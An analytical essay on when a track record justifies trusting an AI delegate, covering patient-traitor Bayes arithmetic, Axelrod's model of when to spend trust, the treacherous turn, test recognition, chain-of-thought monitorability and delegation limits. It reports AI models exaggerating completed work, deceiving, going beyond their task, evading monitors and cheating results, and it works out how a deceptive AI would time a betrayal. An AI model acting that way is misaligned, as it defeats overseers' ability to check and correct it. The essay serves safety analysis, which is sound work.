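An adviser with a weak record can hide part of it. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study someone who runs one test in public and may then run more in private, revealing only the results he likes. Drug companies have this opportunity because they must register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. The law requires them to report all the results, but Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of trials due to report in 2018–19 did so within the one-year limit.

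The possibility of secret tests can hurt even a seller who has run none. In one of their examples, recast here as a sale, a buyer orders three crates if she thinks a product is more than two-thirds likely to be good, two if the chance is between one-third and two-thirds, and none if it is lower. After a public test, she puts the chance at 50%, so she would order two. But she also thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller has run a decisive private test, which he would show her only if the product passed. The probability that the product is good and he shows her nothing is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability that it is bad and he shows her nothing is 0.5. When he shows her nothing, her estimate therefore falls to 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and she orders no crates, even if he never ran a private test.

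He would have avoided this if the public test had left her at 75%. She would already have been ordering as much as she ever does, so he would have had no reason to test again in secret. He could also reassure her if she knew the maximum number of tests he could run, because he could run them all and show her every result. A compulsory register of tests also lets honest sellers prove that they are honest, but somebody has to pay for it and punish those who leave tests out.

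### AI leaderboards and unfinished work

AI developers have used the same freedom. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI systems by users' votes. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

Private testing can raise a company's place on the list without making its models any better. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing every score would let readers allow for this, though developers might then test less and learn less from users. An easier remedy is to collect new votes on the chosen version and ignore the old ones, since the same random error is unlikely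 to recur.

Developers can also train a model on a test's questions, whether or not they mean to. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking that they are fair. Developers who run their systems on their own computers can record the questions during the test, so the organisers have to keep writing new ones. Forecasting tournaments are less vulnerable to this because nobody knows the answers yet. Even secret questions don't help much if an AI system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

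Most of the work people give AI systems has no answer key, so the reward depends on how good the work looks. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified projects, the models often stopped early, reported that they were done, and listed their achievements at length but barely mentioned what was missing. They tended to leave out the parts that were difficult and hard to check. When the researcher asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

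The researcher suspects that training caused this. If graders can't easily tell whether difficult work is complete, training rewards a model for work that seems complete. He also thinks the appearance of AI outputs has been improving faster than their quality. These are one person's impressions from using models that have since been replaced, on unusually difficult tasks. He thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but expected it to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree.

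The natural remedy is to have someone else score the work. Redwood Research found that a separate copy of the model assessed the work reasonably well in straightforward cases, as long as it was told not to trust the first copy's description. In harder cases, the reviewer sometimes accepted the write-up's claim that the work was done, occasionally even when told to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better. A company that chose among systems by such ratings could pick the one that exaggerated most.

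Human experts can do better by ignoring the write-up and checking a random sample of the work itself. If a tenth of a system's reports are misleading, an expert who thoroughly checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one misleading report. But on a large research project each check might take days, and an expert can catch a misleading report only if she can tell good work from bad.

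## Can a good record be preparation for a betrayal?

An expert who checks 30 reports at random will probably catch a delegate that cheats a tenth of the time. The same checks can't identify a delegate that works honestly until the day it has most to gain from cheating, because before that day its record is perfect, just like that of a delegate that will never cheat.

Suppose the bank with the AI payment system thinks there is a 1% chance that the system is a *patient traitor*. It would then approve payments exactly as a loyal system does until one came along that was worth stealing. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after new evidence:

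new odds of a traitor = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it is a traitor / chance of the evidence if it is loyal)

Either kind of system would handle 10,000 ordinary payments without a mistake, so this record leaves the odds unchanged at 1 to 99. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but only for failures that happen by chance.

The same record is excellent evidence of competence. Suppose the bank had started with a 79.2% chance that the system was loyal and competent, a 20% chance that it was loyal but misjudged one payment in 100, and a 0.8% chance that it was a patient traitor. A system that misjudges one payment in 100 has practically no chance of getting 10,000 right in a row, so the bank can rule out the loyal but error-prone system. But the chance of a traitor rises from 0.8% to 1%, because a competent traitor could also have produced this record.

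### Traitors who act early

Real traitors may be less disciplined. If a traitor betrays the bank on any given payment with probability a, a suspicion of p falls after n good decisions to

p(1 − a)ⁿ / [p(1 − a)ⁿ + 1 − p]

| Chance that a traitor acts on any one payment | Suspicion after 1,000 good decisions | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37% | less than one in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.91% | 0.37% |
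| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99% | 0.91% |
| Never acts early | 1% | 1% |

The bank can't tell from the record which row it is in. If it divides its 1% suspicion equally between the first kind of traitor and the last, 10,000 good decisions will reduce its total suspicion to about 0.5%, and a million more won't reduce it further.

A traitor sometimes has a reason not to wait too long. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, model a spy who may have secretly learned to read a rival's messages. The rival prefers to send honest messages but sends misleading ones if it fears the spy is reading them. If the rival were sure the spy would hold back today, it would send honest messages, and the spy would do best to strike. In equilibrium, a spy who can read the messages therefore strikes with some probability in every round, so each quiet round makes the rival less suspicious.

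How fast suspicion falls depends on c, which is what the rival loses by sending a misleading message, as a fraction of the most it can lose to the spy in one round. A quiet round reduces a suspicion of p to less than (p − c)/(1 − c). If c is 0.1 and the rival starts with a suspicion of 50%, six quiet rounds will bring it below 6%. But once suspicion is below 10%, the rival stops sending misleading messages, and a spy who is reading the messages is certain to strike. So if there is a spy, the danger is greatest after the rival has stopped taking this precaution.

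In this model, the spy's prize is the same in every round. A traitor who expects a much larger prize later has more reason to wait.

### When an enemy tells the truth

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In his theory, an adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can tell them apart only by what they do. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate, useful information for a while, and to lie once the stakes are high enough to justify losing the trust he has built.

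Suppose an adviser will give two reports, and a lie in the first will end the listener's trust. An enemy could gain £1,000 by lying in the first report or £10,000 by lying in the second. He will tell the truth the first time, as a friend would, so an honest first report doesn't help the listener tell which he is. If the £10,000 opportunity came first, an enemy would lie at once, so an honest first report would show that the adviser is a friend. The value of the same honest report therefore depends on whether an enemy could gain more by waiting to lie.

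If the two decisions are about equally important and the listener is still wary, an enemy can't follow a predictable plan. If the listener expected him always to lie in the first report, he could win complete trust for the second by being honest, because the listener would take his honesty as proof that he was a friend. He will therefore lie in the first report only some of the time, so an honest report will reduce the listener's suspicion without removing it.

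So to judge loyalty, people need to know what a traitor could have gained on each past occasion, and an ordinary track record doesn't include that. The grain adviser's 95 correct calls would be much stronger evidence of his loyalty if, before one of them, a miller had offered him a fortune to mislead the cooperative.

### Agent Garbo

In the Second World War, German intelligence trusted Juan Pujol, a Spaniard it believed to be a fanatical Nazi spying in Britain. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how Pujol tried three times in 1941 to offer his services to Britain, without success. So he got the Germans to recruit him, went to Lisbon instead of London, and used a guidebook to write reports that he pretended came from Britain, where he had never been. By April 1942 he was in London, where MI5 gave him the codename Garbo. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315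 letters averaging 2,000 words.

MI5 wanted the Germans to trust Garbo so that it could use him to deceive them later. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of his imaginary agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true and postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to help. The Germans told Garbo that they were sorry about the delay and that his latest reports were magnificent.

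Garbo gained more of the Germans' trust on D-Day. He had told them to expect an urgent message at 3 a.m. on 6 June 1944, when he planned to report that the invasion force was about to leave. Their radio operator missed the appointment, so nobody received the warning, but Garbo still got credit for it.

Three days later, in his most important message, he reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, from an army group still waiting in south-east England. The group's 11 divisions did not exist. Throughout July and August the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais to meet the attack, which gave the Allies time to establish themselves in Normandy.

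Garbo's record helped the plan work, but so did Hitler's long-held expectation of an attack near Calais and the supporting reports from MI5's other double agents. Still, the Germans could have asked how many of Garbo's correct reports had arrived in time to do the Allies serious harm. A real spy with 27 sources should have sent some. Counting every accurate report, as one would for a weather forecaster, gave Garbo credit for information that did the Allies almost no harm. The agreement among his sources was no better as evidence, since the same two men had invented them all.

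In Sobel's theory, an enemy who lies eventually loses his credibility. Garbo lied and kept his, perhaps because the Germans could not see what the Allies would otherwise have done. If an attack never comes, the report of it may have been a lie, or the generals may have changed their minds. On 29 July, seven weeks after the message, the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

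### When to spend the trust

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out how long such an agent should wait. He treated double agents, broken codes and secret weapons as versions of the same problem, because using one may reveal it and make it useless later. Axelrod and Iliev restated the model in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014).

In each period the owner of the asset sees the current stakes, s, and uses it if they reach a threshold, T. The average gain when the owner uses it is G. The asset survives being used with probability S, which Axelrod and Iliev call its *stealth*, and survives a period of disuse with probability P, its *persistence*. A gain next period is worth only a fraction w of the same gain now. The value of the asset, V, is then

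V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV

The first part covers periods when the owner uses the asset, and the second covers periods when it stays hidden. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year. An owner who waits for a 5 or a 6 will use the asset in one year out of three, for an average gain of 5.5 per use. Axelrod and Iliev set w at 0.9, assume that use halves the asset's chance of surviving the year, and get these values.

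| Use the asset when the die shows at least | Persistence 10% | Persistence 80% | Persistence 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An owner who will probably lose an unused asset should use it at once, even on a 1. If the asset is certain to survive unused, the owner should wait for a 4. Greater stealth lowers the best threshold, because an owner who can use the asset repeatedly has little reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 80%, the threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 10% to 80%.

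If a traitor is safe while he behaves but his first betrayal is sure to expose him, his persistence is 100% and his stealth is zero. By the same formula, he should wait for a 5, or for the 32 if the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A traitor therefore gains by waiting when betrayal exposes him, good behaviour protects him, and the largest prizes are rare.

He would have about a 16% chance of waiting ten years for that 32 and behaving perfectly throughout. People who saw only his conduct could count those years as some evidence of loyalty. But if they also knew that a 32 had never come up, they would learn nothing about his loyalty from his good behaviour, because he would have behaved well whether or not he was loyal.

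Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. They may have watched an opponent closely for years, but only when he had little reason to surprise them. Axelrod also rejected the sociologist Erving Goffman's suggestion that nothing ought to be trusted once the stakes are high enough, and thought that people have to trust something even then.

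### The treacherous turn

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes a similar argument about AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2014. One proposal for making a superintelligent AI safe is to watch it in a closed environment and release it only if it cooperates. Bostrom objects that an unfriendly AI would cooperate there too, if it were intelligent enough to see that good behaviour would get it released. It would reveal its aims only when it was too strong for people to stop, a change of behaviour known as the *treacherous turn*.

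Axelrod's conditions fit this case well. Developers would probably retrain or shut down an AI they caught betraying them, while one that behaved well could expect to stay in use. The AI would also stand to gain far more by waiting than it could during testing.

Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing a weak AI to drawing samples from a barrel. The samples support statistical conclusions about that barrel, but the behaviour of a much more capable AI comes from a different one. The comparison alone gives little reason to expect different behaviour. Measurements of the electron's mass before and after 2017 also come from different barrels in this sense, and nobody expects them to differ. We need a specific reason to think that greater ability will change how an AI behaves.

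A system's good behaviour could end because it was deceptive all along, but it could also end without any deception. In Arbital's example, programmers train an AI to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is more capable, it finds that giving people drugs produces more smiles. If it had never considered drugs before, its earlier good behaviour wasn't deceptive. The change is a treacherous turn if the AI thinks of drugs early, realises that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, and avoids drugs until they can't interfere.

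Muehlhauser describes a simpler system that passed a test while still doing what the test was meant to prevent. Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to keep them from copying themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast they copied themselves outside the test as well.

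Ofria's simulation rewarded fast copying, but his test deleted organisms that copied quickly during it. Selection therefore favoured organisms that copied quickly only outside the test, though none of them planned to deceive him. The case shows that selection can produce a difference between tested and untested behaviour by accident. It is weaker evidence that ordinary AI training will, because AI developers generally try to reward the same behaviour in tests and outside them.

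### AI systems that recognise tests

OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This makes a good test result less informative, although it doesn't show that the models have bad aims, since a loyal employee can also recognise an inspector. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of certain situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 100 tests, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognises 90 of them, only the other ten can reveal the misbehaviour, and its chance of passing them all rises to 60%.

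Tests still catch some problems. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

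A successful patient traitor would have passed, so GPT-6.1 Astra was not one. It is reassuring that a leading model with these faults showed them before release, and that the company acted on the result. But we can't learn from this case whether any model that passed was hiding similar faults.

A good test result can also mislead because developers trained the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that such training improved older Claude models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised much better, and cut their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. A model could therefore behave well in familiar situations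 and badly in new ones without having planned it.

People can also monitor AI systems while they work, but this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In the institute's experiments, recent models told to break out of weak simulated sandboxes evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did.

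The researchers in that experiment told the models to try, so it measured ability, not inclination. A year earlier, the institute had found that models could deliberately underperform when asked, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Taylor and colleagues do say that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that AI agents sometimes fail to behave as intended. Such failures are concerning, but they aren't evidence of a long-term plan, which would require the system to behave well while it waited.

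### How likely is a patient traitor?

Since the record can't change the bank's 1%, it matters a lot whether that figure was right to begin with. Sceptics argue that AI training is very unlikely to produce a patient traitor. Such a system would need goals that extended far beyond its current task. It would also have to know what its trainers wanted, want something else, and realise that they were training it.

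Training changes a model in whatever way improves its current results. Making its aims slightly longer-term doesn't help until they extend far enough ahead to make deception worthwhile, so it isn't obvious why training would gradually produce such aims. Models also learn a great deal about instructions and ordinary ethics from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. The easiest change may then be to make them pursue what the trainers want, rather than give them another aim and a reason to hide it.

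This argument is stronger about aims than about awareness, because models already recognise many tests. It weakens as developers train systems on longer tasks, although working for several days towards an assigned goal is very different from waiting years to pursue a secret one. A reason to put the figure at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 would reassure the bank more than any number of ordinary payments. But that reason would be about how developers made the system, and someone would have to be able to assess it.

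Others point out that repeated dealings reward even a selfish delegate for loyalty. Sobel's theory helps explain why people can work together for years without binding contracts. Suppose the grain adviser earns £20,000 a year and values each year's fee at 90% of the one before. His fees from next year onward are then worth £180,000 to him now. He will turn down £50,000 from the miller if he would lose his job for taking it. But he would accept £500,000, and he might accept even £50,000 if he were about to retire.

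The cooperative can use this to keep him honest without knowing anything about his character, as long as no single decision is worth too much. It works less well against the AI Bostrom describes, which would have nothing to lose once people could no longer punish it.

Replacing AI models often could also make a patient traitor act sooner. In the game with prizes from 1 to 32, suppose a traitor who behaves well has only an even chance of surviving to the next round. His best plan is then to betray for any prize of 8 or more, which comes up half the time, instead of waiting for the 32. People would be more likely to catch him while the damage was still small. But an AI that expected its successor to share its aims would have less reason to hurry.

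If loyal and treacherous systems differ internally, evidence from inside a model could help tell them apart even when a record of good behaviour can't. Researchers can train a detector on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose a detector flags 80% of treacherous systems and 1% of loyal ones. If it doesn't flag the bank's system, the probability that the system is treacherous falls from 1% to 0.2%. If it flags the system, the probability rises to about 45%.

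Those error rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. Nobody has a collection of AI systems known to have started planning a betrayal without being trained to, so researchers have to train systems to do it deliberately, and those may be easier to recognise. The detector would need its own track record, and it would have none on the cases that matter most. A sufficiently capable AI might also learn to hide the signs. Arbital notes that some of its arguments about outward behaviour also apply to internal evidence that an AI could try to obscure.

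### Would reasons do better?

Asking a patient traitor to explain its past decisions wouldn't expose it. Those decisions were good, so it can give the same good reasons for them that a loyal delegate would. Ten thousand sound explanations, like ten thousand sound decisions, don't change the odds that a delegate is a patient traitor.

Reasons can help when the harmful decision arrives because they concern that decision, while the record covers only earlier ones. They help most when people can check every step. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and turned out to be a traitor, the proof would still be valid, because Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why. Someone who can fully check a decision before acting on it doesn't need the delegate to be loyal.

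Garbo told the Germans on 9 June that the main army was still in south-east England, so the main attack was probably still to come. The Germans could follow this reasoning, and it was sound, but the army didn't exist, and other agents they trusted were also working for MI5. Field Marshal von Rundstedt was so convinced that he overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions from Calais to Normandy.

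Unlike Garbo, AI systems offer a written chain of thought that people can read for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers invest in reading it, but warns that this would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do so might be easily lost. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

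Models also need to write less down than they used to. In the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied both abilities and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

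A model's written reasoning is still worth reading, because it might reveal disloyalty and can certainly reveal a loyal model's mistakes. But a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence of loyalty if the model could have done the important thinking without writing it down.

Reasons therefore protect people best when they rest on facts that someone can check without relying on the delegate. If the grain adviser says to sell because the port has closed, a member of the cooperative can call the port. If he says to sell because of a pattern in his own shipping data, she must again ask whether he has ever had this much to gain by misleading her.

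## How much authority should a record earn?

The cooperative can't change its adviser's character, but it can limit how much he could gain by betraying it. The bank can do the same with its AI payment system. Suppose the system has approved 10,000 payments without a mistake and gains the bank an amount b each time, compared with having a clerk decide. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably no higher than 0.03%. If a failure costs L, delegation pays on average when

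b > 0.0003 × L, or L < b/0.0003 ≈ 3,300b

If the bank saves £2 on each payment, it can let the system approve payments of up to about £6,600 and send larger ones to a clerk. After n clean decisions the limit is nb/3, where b is the saving per payment, so the limit rises in proportion to the number of clean decisions.

This calculation assumes that the 10,000 payments were independent, that they resembled the payments still to come, and that the bank would have discovered any mistakes. It also assumes that a failure costs no more than the payment itself, which would be wrong if a customer sued, and that the bank could survive a failure. At a failure rate of 0.03%, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 decisions, so a good average would not protect a bank that a single failure would ruin.

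The limit is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the highest plausible failure rate, 0.03%. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would now expect about one failure in 10,000, and could accept losses of up to about 10,000b.

But the calculation doesn't protect against a delegate that chooses when to fail, like the patient traitor. Multiplying the failure rate by the cost of a failure makes sense only if failures are no more likely when they cost more. Suppose the bank has no cap, and the system correctly approves 10,000 payments of £100 and then sends £1 million to a thief. It has failed once in 10,001 payments, well within the 0.03% limit, but the bank has gained £20,000 and lost £1 million.

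A cap makes each theft smaller, but a traitor could still approve 1,000 fraudulent payments of £6,600 in one afternoon. The bank also needs to limit the total the system can pay out before someone checks. The right limit depends on how likely the system is to be a traitor, which the bank can't learn from ordinary payments.

### Advice, reversible decisions and irreversible ones

The cost of a failure also depends on whether people can reject or undo what the delegate decides.

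| Authority | What limits the damage | Most relevant record |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that a person may reject | The person's ability to spot bad advice | How people do with the adviser, compared with how they do alone |
| Decisions that people can reverse | How quickly someone notices and undoes a mistake | The failure rate, and the time people took to find and repair failures |
| Decisions that nobody can reverse | The delegate's own competence and loyalty | Decisions with equally high stakes and equally strong temptations, which are rare |

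The Hurricane Center began at the first level, by consulting AI models alongside its older ones. Advice is safer than a decision only if people would reject bad advice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies test this by planting deliberately flawed proposals among those that AI systems submit for approval, and counting how many the people in charge override. American airports similarly test security staff by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. If managers caught all of 30 planted flaws, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10% for flaws of that kind. The true rate could be higher, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. If managers approve nearly everything, the AI system is in effect making the decisions, and its stakes limit should be set accordingly.

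For a reversible decision, L is mainly the damage done before someone steps in. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If such a failure did 1,000b of damage an hour, the total would be about 2,800b, just within the limit for 10,000 clean decisions. A delay of a day would bring the damage to 24,000b.

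Delays are likely to be longest when many things go wrong at once. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts of AI activity a week, so a burst of 5,000 flags would take them almost two years to clear. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but their record of repairing isolated mistakes quickly is weak evidence of how they would cope with thousands at once.

Irreversible decisions at an AI company can include releasing a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. People still make these decisions at the leading companies, and Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the ones it will never delegate. A long record of reversible decisions doesn't justify delegating them. Other people may have been correcting the delegate's mistakes, or the delegate may be a traitor who has been waiting for an irreversible decision. Even without a traitor, a decision that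 could cause a loss of a million times b would require a record of three million clean, comparable decisions.

Organisations can sometimes make part of such a decision reversible. A company can offer a new model to 1% of its customers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It can't withdraw a model after publishing the weights, because other people will have copies.

### When developers update the system

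A record belongs to one version of a system in one setting. Developers often have to update medical AI because its performance declines as patients, diseases and record-keeping software change. But updates create a problem that Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls *update opacity*, which means that experts can't say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. A doctor might see two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and get a different diagnosis from the system for each. She can't assume that the second is right, because an update that improves average accuracy can still introduce errors in some cases.

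In an invented example, the old version misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, all blurred. The doctor has learned to double-check blurred scans and catches 90 of the mistakes, so she misses ten. The new version misreads only 60 scans, 20 blurred and 40 clear. She catches 18 of the mistakes on blurred scans but none on clear ones, so she misses 42. The system has become more accurate, but the doctor and the system together now make more than four times as many mistakes.

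In experiments by Bansal and colleagues that Hatherley cites, updates to an AI system caused steep drops in the accuracy of people working with it. Their accuracy recovered as they learned how the new version behaved, but in a hospital, patients could suffer in the meantime. The same problem can arise when two hospitals retrain their copies of a system on their own patients, because a doctor who moves between them can't rely on what she learned about the system at the first.

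Developers can measure an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, it is 860 out of 900, or about 96%. Choosing more compatible updates protects what users have learned, but usually means giving up some of the improvement. Calculating compatibility reliably requires knowing the right answers, but for some conditions, such as sepsis, doctors have no agreed definition or test.

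Hatherley also considers giving doctors explanations of why two versions differ, or cards listing what has changed. He worries that the explanations would only approximate the real reasons, and that both the explanations and the cards would add to doctors' workload. Until something better exists, he thinks models simple enough for people to understand may often be the best choice when the stakes are high. These models may be less accurate, but people don't always make better decisions with a more accurate system, as the experiment with recruiters showed.

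Running the old and new versions together for a while might take less work. In the example, the doctor could double-check every clear scan that the two versions disagree on. If she caught 90% of the mistakes on the scans she checked, only six would get past her. This works only while the old version is still reliable, and developers may be replacing it because it has become unreliable.

The bank faces a similar choice. If it treats an updated payment system as entirely new, 100 clean decisions will justify a limit of only about 33b. It can test the new version faster by running it on the 10,000 old payments, provided the developers didn't train it on them. It should still keep the limit low at first, because the old payments won't include the latest kinds of fraud.

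### When people can check every output

A delegate doesn't need a track record if people can check each output before they use it. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. That base rate would have been a strong reason to doubt Alpöge's proof if nobody could have checked it, but once Lean had verified each step, the earlier failures no longer mattered.

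The system that settled another famous problem had hardly any track record. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, and about 10,000 agents running on it found the proof by 5 September. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The agents had produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person at least 3,500 years to read full-time.

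OpenAI also published a version for people to read, but nobody had to follow it to know that the result was correct. Such checks used to be rare because writing proofs in a form that computers could verify was extremely tedious until very recently, as *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) explains. People still have to rely on Lean. They must also make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out, but they can do that without knowing anything about the system that found the proof.

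An imperfect check can also raise the stakes limit. If clerks independently catch 99% of the payment system's mistakes, the limit rises from 3,300b to 330,000b, minus the cost of the clerks. But a traitor would deliberately make the mistakes that clerks miss.

Most policy decisions have no check like Lean. A computer can verify that a new bus timetable gives every bus a driver and keeps every shift within the legal limit, but not that the council should cut the evening service to a village. That depends on how many people would lose their jobs or stop visiting relatives, and on how much those losses matter compared with the money saved. Some of the facts will emerge only after the cut, others never will, and people who agree on the facts could still disagree about the decision.

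In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith groups some political debates with philosophy and futurism, where people argue and reach a view but don't then get to see the answer. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these areas than in the sciences. An AI system can still do the checkable parts of the work, such as finding a mistake in a budget, but that doesn't earn it authority over the rest.

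### Handing over research on AI safety

AI safety research includes both kinds of work, and companies have started delegating it to AI along with their other research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised and approved the results.

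In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone evaluating a textbook on string theory can check the equations, or look at the authors' reputations and how the publisher reviewed the book. A track record is evidence about the process, and people depend on it more when they are less able to judge the work.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating safety research that people can test by experiment. AI systems could run a huge number of experiments to find out how far good work on checkable tasks carries over to tasks people can't check. Developers might train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones they can still mark, which would help them predict how it will do on problems too hard to mark. Carlsmith accepts that this inference fails if the system is scheming. He also stresses that using AI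 researchers as good as the best human experts doesn't require people to stop supervising them.

A newly trained system has no record of long projects, but developers could try to create one by leaving two years of safety research out of the training data and seeing whether the system makes the same discoveries. Supporters of this idea would compare the system with the researchers it would replace, who also make mistakes and leak secrets, rather than with a perfect one. That standard is fair for ability but harder to apply to trustworthiness, because copies of one AI system can all go wrong at the same time.

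In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in other models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the test scores to improve the method. The best of their methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. But each person had up to eight hours and only one attempt, while the agents could try many times. In addition, 2.4% of the agents' results were excluded for cheating. The agents have therefore earned some authority to search for ways to improve a score under supervision, but they haven't shown that they can judge whether a better score means a safer model.

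*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of judgement could go badly wrong even if no AI system is scheming. Someone must combine all the research into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be dangerous. Human judgement is unreliable on such questions, so training AI systems to satisfy human reviewers would tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, and experiments helped to correct them, but safety researchers might discover their mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

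The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is, the chance of scheming is about 5%, even if nobody made a mistake. AI researchers that share training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

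Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems as researchers, using finished projects that the systems haven't seen and questions that experts can mark but the test's supervisors can't. These tests would produce a useful record, but it wouldn't cover the hardest judgements about future systems. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence of good aims. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that developers had trained to be misaligned.

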